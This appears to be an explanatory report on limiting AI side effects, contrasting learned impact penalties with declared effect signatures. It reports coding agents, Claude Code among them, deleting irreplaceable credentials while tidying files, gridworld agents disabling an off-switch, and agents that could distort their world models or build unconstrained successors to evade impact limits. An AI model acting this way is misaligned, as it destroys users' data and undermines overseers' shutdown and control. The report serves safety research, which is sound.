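# Declared effect signatures as an alternative to learned impact penalties

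## What is a side effect, and what are the two ways to limit it?

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an AI agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to complete a task, such as a robot that carries boxes or a language model that runs commands on someone's files. Side effects can do damage even when the agent succeeds. For example, a robot may deliver a box but break a vase on the way.

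There are two quite different ways to limit side effects. An *impact penalty* measures how much the agent disturbs and lowers its score accordingly. An *effect signature*, a term from programming language design, is the part of a tool's declared interface that lists the kinds of change the tool may make, so that software can refuse any others. Signatures are easier to understand and check, and a developer who could rely on them alone would avoid a good deal of difficult machine learning. It is less clear how far they can replace impact penalties.

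### The robot and the vase

Work on impact penalties uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score. A *state* is a complete description of the agent's surroundings at one moment. In each state the agent picks an *action*, the surroundings move to a new state (perhaps with some randomness), and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time, usually counting later rewards for a little less than earlier ones. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds an action for doing nothing, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for a step.

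The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. A robot earns reward for moving a box from one side of a room to the other, with a vase of water in its path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so a robot that has learned its task well will probably knock it over. Amodei and colleagues call this indifference, because a reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives everything else a value of zero. An agent that maximises such a reward will cause major disruption elsewhere if that brings even a tiny gain on the task.

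A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption. A ban on all irreversible change would also fail, because some tasks require it. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with the eggs an agent has to break to make an omelette. Both breakages are permanent, but the robot could have walked around the vase.

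Some side effects are welcome, and there is no reason to prevent those. Amodei and colleagues still expect side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of a room or an office tends to reflect what people want, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make it worse. Without that expectation, it would make little sense to discourage change in general before knowing which changes matter.

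### The frame problem

The designer's difficulty is related to the *frame problem*, which researchers ran into in 1969 when they were trying to describe actions in formal logic. They needed a way to state what an action does not change without writing it all out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules, which say that an object has the new colour after somebody paints it and the new position after somebody moves it. Suppose a red object is in the house, and somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. But the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. The obvious fix is to add *frame axioms*, which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change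 its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties need almost M × N such statements. Fifty actions and a thousand properties would need close to fifty thousand, nearly all of them too obvious for anyone to think of writing down.

Logicians addressed this with a default rule called the *common sense law of inertia*. They assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. The rule has to allow for exceptions that nobody foresaw, such as moving the object into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express such a rule because in it a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, so researchers developed other logics that can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

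Philosophers took up a wider question, still disputed, about how a reasoner could work out which consequences of an action are relevant. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard also moves any spoon in the cup and exposes a patch of shelf. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the exposed shelf matters more.

Research on side effects has used the comparison repeatedly. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) states it most clearly: just as the frame problem requires specifying everything an action does not affect, the side-effects problem requires specifying everything the agent should not affect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) makes the same point about rewards. It may be easy to reward an agent for making a widget, but it is hard to penalise the multitude of possible bad effects.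 *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) draws the comparison with formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such a specification must name the many quantities that the program does not change, whereas reward functions are likely to cover the task but leave out what should stay the same.

The parallel holds up to a point. The law of inertia predicts what will happen, and it succeeds because most actions leave most things as they were. A designer needs a rule about what the agent ought to do. No robot could literally "change nothing else" while crossing a room, because it would scuff the floor. So this rule, like the law of inertia, has to be a default with exceptions, and the two remedies state it differently. An impact penalty amounts to an instruction to change as little else as possible. An effect signature amounts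 to an instruction to make no other changes unless they are of a kind it lists. Software engineers needed this second wording well before anyone applied it to AI agents. *"And nothing else"* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1993) traced the length and clumsiness of many program specifications to the lack of a way to express that a procedure "changes nothing else", and adapted a solution to the frame problem to supply one.

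### Charging for change, or refusing it

An impact penalty leaves the task reward in place and subtracts something from it at each step. The amount is the measured difference between the state that the agent has brought about and a *baseline*, usually the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, multiplied by a *penalty weight*, λ. This weight sets how much reward the agent gives up to avoid one unit of impact. The two best-known measures are *relative reachability*, which counts the states that an action has made unreachable or harder to reach, and *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. The designer doesn't have to specify that the vase should be protected. Such penalties are learned in the sense that the agent can compute them while it learns how its environment works, as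 in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, so the agent can still make the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues want the penalty to outweigh the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the large reward for cooking. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* objects that penalties on lost reachability or lost utility apply to all irreversible effects, including those that people want.

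An effect signature starts from the tools through which the agent acts. Lucassen (1987), in *Types and Effects*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed programming languages in which every expression has a type, for the sort of value it may return, and an effect, for the changes it may make and the part of the program's memory in which it may make them. The rules that check these declarations before the program runs form an *effect system*. Leijen (2014), in *Koka*, built a language on the same principle, with a function's potential effects visible in its signature, and Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, have extended it to AI agents, whose declared limits a compiler or a runtime monitor enforces. The labels can be very simple. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, use four:

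- *pure*, for a tool that only computes an answer from its inputs;
- *read*, for one that looks at the state without changing it;
- *write*, for a change that somebody can correct later;
- *destructive*, for a change that nobody can take back.

They classify tools by consequence rather than mechanism. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox.

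A signature has no weight to tune, and no amount of reward permits a kind of change that isn't on its list. Krakovna and colleagues criticize constraints in general for this inflexibility, which they think work well only where the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. Their example is a rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable. This forbids making an omelette, even when someone wants one, because broken eggs can't be restored. A signature can avoid this problem because its author can list egg-breaking as permitted, but listing only "breaks eggs" doesn't limit how many eggs the agent may break.

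The two traditions also use the phrase "side effect" differently, which causes confusion. For Lucassen, as for programmers generally, a side effect is any change that a computation makes beyond returning a value. Saving a document is a side effect in that sense, even when the user asked for it. In the safety sense it is not a side effect, because the task required it. A complete and accurate list of everything a tool may change therefore doesn't show which of those changes the task required. This report uses "effect" for the programmer's notion and "side effect" for a change that the task did not require.

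### Two files on a shared drive

For example, a user might tell an agent to free 10 GB on a shared drive that is filling up. The drive holds two large files: File A, which contains scratch data that nobody will miss, and File B, which contains the only copy of some cryptographic keys. Deleting either file would free enough space.

Each file is present, archived or deleted. Archiving moves a file off the drive, and the agent can restore it later. The agent can also delete a present or archived file, which is irreversible. Two files with three possible conditions each give nine states.

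| | B present | B archived | B deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A present** | Start: no space freed | Space freed, keys recoverable | Space freed, keys lost |
| **A archived** | Space freed, keys in place | Space freed, keys recoverable | Space freed, keys lost |
| **A deleted** | Space freed, keys in place | Space freed, keys recoverable | Space freed, keys lost |

Eight of the nine states satisfy the request, but in three of those eight the keys are permanently lost. A reward that depends only on free space gives all eight the same score. Under Kovalenko and Redchych's labels, archiving is a write and deleting is destructive, whichever file the agent picks. The files' conditions are symmetrical, since deleting either file frees the space in one step and permanently removes that file. The nine states don't include the fact that B matters to the people who use the drive and A doesn't.

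Agents do make this mistake. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a directory of five files. Two were trash, two belonged to a project, and one was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent would have removed the trash and asked about the rest. Three of the four destroyed the credentials. One of those three, Claude Code, deleted every file in the directory, which would still pass a test that checked only whether the trash was gone.

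### Able, permitted, wanted

Whether the agent is able to delete file B, whether it is permitted to, and whether the user would want it to are separate questions. Ability depends on the agent's tools and its skill with them. An agent that can type commands may be able to delete a file even where the rules reserve deletion for an administrator. The agent's *granted authority* is everything its permissions allow, whether or not the user wants it done. On most shared drives, an agent with permission to delete A also has permission to delete B. The user was thinking about disk space and has not mentioned the keys, but wants them left alone.

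Users could list the side effects that are off limits. When Qu and colleagues included an explicit statement of what the user had agreed to, Claude Code never overstepped in the scenarios they compared. When they removed the statement and changed nothing else, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. But in ordinary use people rarely list what is off limits, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives reasons why they could not list everything: new sub-goals emerge while the agent works, outside conditions change, and the agent has to replan.

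*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) distinguishes whether an action would follow the rules from whether it would do what the user wanted. Before a system allows an action, software can compute a yes-or-no answer to the first question, then confirm it afterwards. It can only estimate the answer to the second, and it gets no certain answer later because even the user's feedback is influenced by how things turned out. An effect signature addresses the first question, while an impact penalty is better understood as a crude estimate of what the user wants, made without consulting them and on the assumption that people mostly want things left as they are.

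An agent's permissions can allow something the user doesn't want, and a user can want something the agent shouldn't be permitted to do. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) addresses the first problem, where standing permissions allow a tool call that the user's current request does not, as in the shared drive example. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes a case of the second, in which making permissions follow a user's wishes more closely would be a mistake. A customer-service agent serves many people with conflicting goals, and if any one customer's wishes could settle what the agent may do, that customer could use it against the others.

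## How do learned impact penalties work, and how far have they got?

Written as a formula, the reward that an agent receives at each step under an impact penalty is

task reward − λ × d(s; b)

where s is the agent's current state, b is the baseline and d measures how far apart they are. The designer chooses b, d and λ. Researchers have put most of their effort into b and d, because some plausible choices make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty at all.

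### Counting lost states

An obvious measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the *reachability* of state y from state x. In its undiscounted form, this is the probability that an agent doing its best to get from x to y would ever arrive. The discounted form also multiplies by a number just below 1, such as 0.99, for each step taken, so that distant states count as less reachable. The *unreachability* penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state.

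Unreachability hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent makes it impossible to get back, and then it can't rise any further. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes a "what the hell effect": once the task has forced an agent to do one irreversible thing, such as breaking eggs, the agent has no incentive to avoid other permanent damage. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to remove this effect. It looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

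d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all N states. For each state x, the loss is its reachability from the baseline minus its reachability from the agent's current state. Negative differences count as zero, so making a state easier to reach adds nothing to the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues compared unreachability and relative reachability in a *gridworld*, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. A box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The agent cannot restore the exact starting position after either route. The box cannot be moved out of the corner, and if the agent pushes it back from the right, the agent ends up on the wrong side of it. The unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum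 for both routes, and the agent takes the short one. The relative reachability penalty is larger for the corner route, because every state with the box anywhere else becomes unreachable. On a scale where 0 is the unsafe behaviour and 1 is the best possible, agents with no penalty or with the unreachability penalty scored 0, and agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1.

The shared drive from the previous section is small enough to work out by hand. The agent starts with both files present and can reach all nine states. If it does nothing, that remains so. If it deletes file A, the scratch data, it can still keep, archive or delete file B, so three states are left. With undiscounted reachability, the other six have each dropped from 1 to 0, and the penalty is 6/9, or 2/3. Deleting file B, the keys, gives exactly the same sum. Deleting both files leaves one state and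 costs 8/9. Archiving costs nothing, because the agent can restore the file. (With a discount of 0.99 per step, archiving costs about 0.003 and deleting about 0.66.)

Archiving and deleting free the same space, so any λ above zero makes the agent archive, and the penalty protects the keys even though nobody mentioned them. But if the drive has no archive, each file is either present or deleted, which gives four possible states. Deleting either file leaves two of them reachable, so the penalty is 1/2. If freeing the space earns a reward of 1, the agent deletes a file when λ is below 2 and does nothing when λ is above 2. No value of λ makes it prefer deleting the scratch data to deleting the keys, because the penalty is the same for both.

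Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it, and learning the weights from human feedback. Giving extra weight to the states where the keys survive would solve the example, but people would have to supply that information.

### Counting lost goals

Attainable utility preservation measures the same sort of loss by goals instead of states. In the version that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, the designer supplies a set of *auxiliary rewards*, which stand for other things the agent might have been asked to do. For each auxiliary reward i, the agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, a). This is the most reward of that kind it could expect to collect, counting later reward for less, if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the definitions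 are:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the ordinary task reward. Dividing by the scale makes the penalty a fraction of what the agent could achieve by waiting, so it doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it penalizes gains in ability as much as losses.

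The auxiliary rewards don't have to include what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues argue that goals are linked, so an accident that ruins one tends to ruin many. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and a broken machine rules out everything it could have made. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one. They tested this by choosing the auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough in their box-pushing test. If goals were not linked, the agent would have needed an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

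For the shared drive, take two auxiliary rewards, "A present" and "B present", each with value 1 if the agent can still bring that file back and 0 if it can't. Doing nothing keeps both values at 1, so the scale is 2. Deleting B lowers one value from 1 to 0, and the scaled penalty is 1/2. Other sets of goals give other answers:

| Action | Relative reachability | AUP with both goals | AUP with only "A present" | AUP with only "B present" |
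|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive either file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete A (scratch data) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Delete B (keys) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

With only "B present" in the set, AUP does what the user would want. With only "A present", deleting the keys incurs no penalty and deleting the scratch data is heavily penalized, so on a drive with no archive the penalty would push the agent towards deleting the keys. Random rewards don't solve this either, because the two files play symmetrical roles and the penalty for deleting each is the same on average over many random draws.

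### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline hardly matters on the shared drive, because nothing changes there unless the agent acts, but it matters a great deal once other people are around. Krakovna and colleagues built two conveyor-belt tests to show why.

In the first test, a dish of sushi travels along a belt towards a customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, and it can leave the dish alone without taking any extra steps. If the baseline is the *starting state*, the customer's meal counts as damage because eating can't be undone. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With relative reachability or an AUP-style measure and a starting-state baseline, the score fell to 0 because the agent took the dish off the belt. This is *interference*, which means preventing changes that the agent had nothing to do with. On a shared drive, the same baseline would give an agent a reason to stop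 colleagues from deleting their own files.

The *inaction* baseline avoids this by asking what the state would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for the meal. This baseline has a different fault, which shows up in the other test. A vase is heading for the end of the belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call *offsetting*. With discounted relative reachability the score was 0, against 0.98 for an agent with no penalty. Similarly, an agent that had earned its reward by archiving a file could then restore the file and fill the drive up again.

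Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it there is the same as doing nothing, so there is no further penalty to escape. However, this baseline can miss delayed damage. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. The remedy is to simulate the future with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing afterwards. With this addition, relative reachability and the AUP-style measure both did well on all three of Krakovna and colleagues' tests.

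These scores are only limited evidence about the penalties. An agent with no penalty already does well on the sushi and vase tests, so those tests check only that a penalty does no harm. The box test is the only one where a penalty prevented harm. Krakovna and colleagues also chose λ separately for each penalty and test, by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best score. That score included the side effect, which a designer could not have measured without foreseeing it.

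People sometimes want an agent to offset its effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a good baseline would let an agent undo the means to its task but not the result, and that no existing baseline does this.

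### The five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues ran a broader comparison on five small boards. In each, the agent could earn 1 point for its task, and the experimenters recorded a hidden penalty of 2 points if it caused a particular side effect:

- *Box*: pushing a crate into a corner on the way to the goal.
- *Person*: bumping into a human who is pacing up and down.
- *Off-switch*: disabling a switch that would otherwise shut the agent down after two steps.
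- *Vase*: rescuing a vase from a belt and then putting it back.
- *Pallet*: stopping a moving pallet from reaching a human.

The AUP agents used 30 random auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67. All the agents except the ordinary learner and the "AUP without planning" agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board.

| Agent | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
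| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

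The off-switch example shows why AUP penalizes gains. If the agent does nothing, it will be shut down and lose the ability to pursue any goal. Disabling the switch preserves that ability, which is a gain relative to the baseline, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

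The agent without planning failed the same test because it looked only one step ahead. On the first step, it compared disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later, and the two are almost equally good for staying switched on. With a single auxiliary reward for staying on, the unscaled penalty is 1. If the agent had compared disabling the switch with actually being shut down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor on later reward. The experiment set γ to 0.996, which would make the penalty 250.

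Relative reachability failed two of the five tests. Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and to the fact that it penalizes only losses. They expect that it would pass all five if it used a stepwise baseline and also penalized gains. This suggests that the choice of baseline matters more than whether a penalty counts states or goals.

The experiment's result is also sensitive to λ. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals. The penalty therefore equals the scale, and the net reward is 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task.

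### What the agent learns and what a person still sets

The agent estimates from experience which states it can reach, or how much of each auxiliary reward it could collect, so nobody has to tell it that a crate pushed into a corner is stuck there.

A person still decides how to divide the world into states, which action counts as doing nothing, which baseline to use and whether to penalize gains as well as losses. They also choose the auxiliary rewards, or the procedure that generates them, and set λ. In the gridworlds, the experimenters supplied a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Exact relative reachability also compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues describe as intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld, so they suggest using a representative sample of states.

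### SafeLife

The largest test of these ideas in the research covered here came in 2020 and used a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes to life when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living square dies unless two or three are. These rules produce intricate patterns that a single change can destroy. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) puts an agent into this world. The agent earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red ones. Between them lie fragile green patterns that have no effect on its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

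Wainwright and Eckersley wanted to know whether an agent could learn to leave the green patterns alone without being told to, so they considered it cheating to penalize touching green cells directly. Instead, they applied a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. When λ was large, the agents never finished their tasks. In levels with *spawners*, which create new living cells at random, the agents tended to destroy the spawners to stop new patterns from appearing, a larger-scale version of the sushi problem.

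*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tried AUP on the same game, SafeLife, which has billions of states, too many to give each one a random reward as in the gridworlds. The experimenters let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a neural network to compress each screen the agent had seen into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward and did not choose it for any connection with green cells. The agent spent the next million steps learning to maximise it, then 3.9 million learning the real task under the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm for all five million steps without a penalty. Each run used eight randomly generated levels for both training and testing.

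| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells (six million steps) | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% of the unpenalised agent's |

In the three tasks without spawners, where almost nothing changes unless the agent changes it, a penalty on every changed cell protected green cells better than AUP but reduced reward more. In tasks with spawners, the agent under that penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. AUP's advantage was that it penalized only lightly the changes the agent could easily reverse, such as moving a crate.

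These results were good for 2020 but not very stable. In a second set of runs on the first task, the same AUP settings earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward with just over half of its side effects, a much smaller reduction than in the table. Results also varied with the levels the generator produced. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one made results worse, the opposite of the effect in the gridworlds, and the experimenters couldn't explain why. When they raised the final λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

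### Which changes count?

Some objections to impact penalties would remain even if the engineering worked. The most basic concerns what the agent measures. Every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, and nearly all of these changes matter to no one. Counting only large objects doesn't solve the problem. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, retells a thought experiment in which an AI works out that its actions have nudged the Earth slightly, enough to shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would count as trivial compared with that shift.

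Lindner and colleagues give the more everyday example of an AI that runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases more oxygen, which is harmless. Raising λ eventually shuts the plant down, but the agent doesn't learn to prefer the oxygen at any setting. The shared-drive example has the same problem. Lindner and colleagues add that an impact penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

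In 2019 AI safety researchers debated these worries on the forum LessWrong, under the title *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. One contributor thought a workable penalty would need a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge it. Getting that description might take as much human input as teaching an AI human values directly, which would make the penalty redundant. Krakovna shared some of this concern and expected AUP with random goals to reward particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent that can't perceive air molecules would avoid this problem, but it might also miss poisonous gas.

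She replied that a penalty can be useful without being free of human values, as long as it is easier to design than a full account of them. She suggested that the agent might be able to generalise from a broad enough sample of goals that people care about. She pointed to *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, whose method infers what to leave alone from the way people have already arranged their surroundings, with no further human input.

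Naiff and Goel give further reasons to expect that impact is easier to learn than value. An impact measure can safely err towards overestimating impact, since this makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. It can also use proxies. Even if nobody cares about the Moon for its own sake, its disappearance would reliably indicate that something people do care about had changed. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a major event, and a designer could combine their views by counting an act as impactful if anyone thinks it is.

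The shared drive example partly supports both sides. Somebody has to tell the agent that file B matters, but adding "B present" to a list of goals is far less work than specifying everything the user values.

### Chaos, inaction and hidden states

Small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. Taking a different route to work can change who meets whom, and so which people are later born. If a penalty counts such effects, every action is high-impact and the agent does nothing. Krakovna warned in the LessWrong discussion that if the penalty ignores them, an agent that predicts them better than people can might use them on purpose. The easiest remedy she saw was to limit how well the agent can model the effects of its actions, but this would also make it less useful. She was less worried that chaos makes every action irreversible, since an agent can still preserve options. For example,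 leaving a vase unbroken makes it easier to have vases in any version of the future.

Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it is dangerous. A self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it stopped steering. Krakovna and colleagues note that, with this baseline, the car would avoid a penalty for almost any side effect, even spilling coffee inside it, because the crash would have spilt the coffee anyway. A baseline of "keep following the road" would be better, but one like it is hard to define for every task.

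All of these measures also assume that the agent knows what state the world is in. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that this makes them hard to apply to advanced agents, whose surroundings are too large and open-ended to observe in full. Such an agent would have to estimate its impact from its own model of the world. Naiff and Goel point out that this gives it a reason to distort the model until its actions look harmless, and they found little research on the problem. They also discuss how an agent could get round limits on its own power by building a second agent that the limits don't cover.

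### Setting the weight

To choose λ cautiously, Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This worked in their box test. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range may be very narrow, in which case a designer lowering λ in fixed steps could jump straight from an idle agent to a harmful one. Naiff and Goel add that the designer might not notice this if the agent can foresee long-term effects that people can't.

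There may be no good setting at all. Rohin Shah, a researcher quoted in the LessWrong discussion, says people want an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and leave the AI able to do useful work. He expects a strong trade-off between the first two and the third. The SafeLife results count somewhat against this, since AUP reduced side effects, and on two of the four tasks it also earned more reward. But those results concern damage to patterns in a game, and preventing every catastrophe is much harder.

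### The research in 2025 and 2026

Krakovna wrote in 2019 that the most informative next step would be to take impact measures beyond gridworlds, for example to Atari games. SafeLife partly did this, but progress since then has been slow. In 2025, Osogami still described the measures as applicable only to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, and noted that little work existed on agents that see only part of their surroundings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites only papers from 2017 to 2020 as examples of the side-effects literature. It describes inaction in that literature as a reference point for measuring how much an agent has changed, rather than a standard for how well it has done.

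Most practical interest has moved to agents built on language models. Kovalenko and Redchych observe that research on side effects in these agents has mostly been about testing. ToolEmu, for example, replaces real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that testers can see risky actions without real consequences.

Some researchers do use penalties with such agents, though in a simpler form. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among favours set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The experimenters had identified this harm in advance, so their penalty is closer to subtracting reward for a broken vase than to relative reachability or AUP. *Calibrating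 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) follows the general approach more directly, replacing AUP's learned values with any scoring function and adjusting λ while the system runs.

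## How do declared effect signatures work, and what do they guarantee?

A compiler checks an effect signature by working out which operations a program might perform and comparing them with the declared list. Unlike computing an impact penalty, this doesn't require predicting what an agent's actions will make possible or impossible. Programming language researchers developed this way of checking programs in the 1980s, and it also applies to AI agents that act by running code or calling tools.

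### Adding effects to types

An ordinary type describes the value an expression returns. A function that takes a file name and returns the number of bytes freed has the same type whether it archives the file or destroys it. In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) uses ordinary types to prove two properties of agents. A well-typed agent either returns a value of the right type or fails in a well-defined way, and its main loop stops after a set number of steps, provided every model and tool call finishes. An agent that deletes every file on a drive can have both properties. Liu leaves an effect system as an extension.

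Lucassen and Gifford (1988), in *Polymorphic Effect Systems*, kept track of effects alongside types. A common way to write the two together is

Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε

which means that, given the types of the variables listed in Γ, expression e has type τ and effects ε. In the programming language Flix, for example, a function that adds 1 to a number has no effects, while one that prints "Hello World!" has the effect IO, short for input and output. Flix's *Taming Impurity with Polymorphic Effects* explains that if the programmer leaves IO out of the second signature, the compiler reports an error.

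Lucassen and Gifford were interested in parallel computers, not safety, and wanted a compiler to discover which parts of a program could run at the same time. Two parts may interfere if one writes to memory that the other reads or writes. Earlier compilers estimated effects by tracing which procedures call which, but Lucassen explains that this can only be approximate once a program can pass procedures as values. If programmers declare effects at certain points, the compiler only has to verify those declarations and can infer most of the rest.

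The rules for combining effects are short:

- A constant has no effects, and neither does a function that nobody has called yet.
- A request for an operation has that operation as its effect.
- Doing e₁ and then e₂ has the effects ε₁ ∪ ε₂, meaning everything in either set.
- "If e₀ then e₁ else e₂" has the effects ε₀ ∪ ε₁ ∪ ε₂.
- Calling a function adds the effects in its signature.

The "if" rule counts the effects of both branches because the compiler can't generally know which one will run. For example, suppose a program for the shared drive archives file A if the drive is full and otherwise deletes file B, which holds the keys. Its effects include deleting B. The compiler rejects the program unless the signature lists this deletion, even if the drive is always full and the program would never delete B. The last rule matters because a function's effects are part of its type, so they stay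 with it when a program stores the function in a data structure or passes it to code that someone else compiled.

An effect system is *sound* if a program that passes the check never performs an undeclared effect. More exactly, if the checker accepts a program e with effects ε, every operation e performs when it runs belongs to ε. The usual proof goes through a run one step at a time. Each step either performs an operation in ε or computes something without adding to the effects the rest of the program can have.

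A program that passes the check stays within its signature even if its author was careless, confused or malicious, which is the main reason to use signatures with AI agents. But the signature is only an upper bound on the program's effects. The program may never use some of the effects it declares, and because the effects form a set, the signature doesn't show how often it uses the others.

### Kind and footprint

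Lucassen described an effect by its *sort*, such as reading or writing, and its *extent*, the memory involved. The extent is harder to write down because a compiler can't determine exact memory locations before the program runs. Variable names are unreliable, since two variables can share a name and the same location can pass from one variable to another. Data types don't work either, because one piece of memory may serve as a table in one part of a program and as an array in another. Lucassen therefore used *regions*, sets of memory locations that a programmer can refer to in a signature.

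Each operation an agent's tools can perform has a *kind* of effect, such as archiving or deleting, and a *footprint*, the particular resources it may read or change. A designer can restrict either one.

For the shared drive, a signature by kind might be

free space : report ! {archive any file, restore any file}

and a signature by footprint might be

free space : report ! {archive A, restore A, delete A}

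Of the nine states in the original example, each signature leaves only a few within reach:

| Signature | States within reach | Those with space freed | Can the agent destroy the keys? | On a drive with no archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive or restore any file | 4 | 3 | No | The agent can't free any space |
| Any operation on A, none on B | 3 | 2 | No | The agent can delete A |
| Archive or restore A only | 2 | 1 | No | The agent can't free any space |

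The signature by kind protects the keys even if its author doesn't know they exist. But it lets the agent move them off the drive, which could stop a system that relies on them until somebody restores the file. Including "restore" is worthwhile because the agent couldn't undo its own mistake without it. The signature by footprint keeps the keys where they are but lets the agent permanently destroy A, so its author needs to know that A is disposable and B is not.

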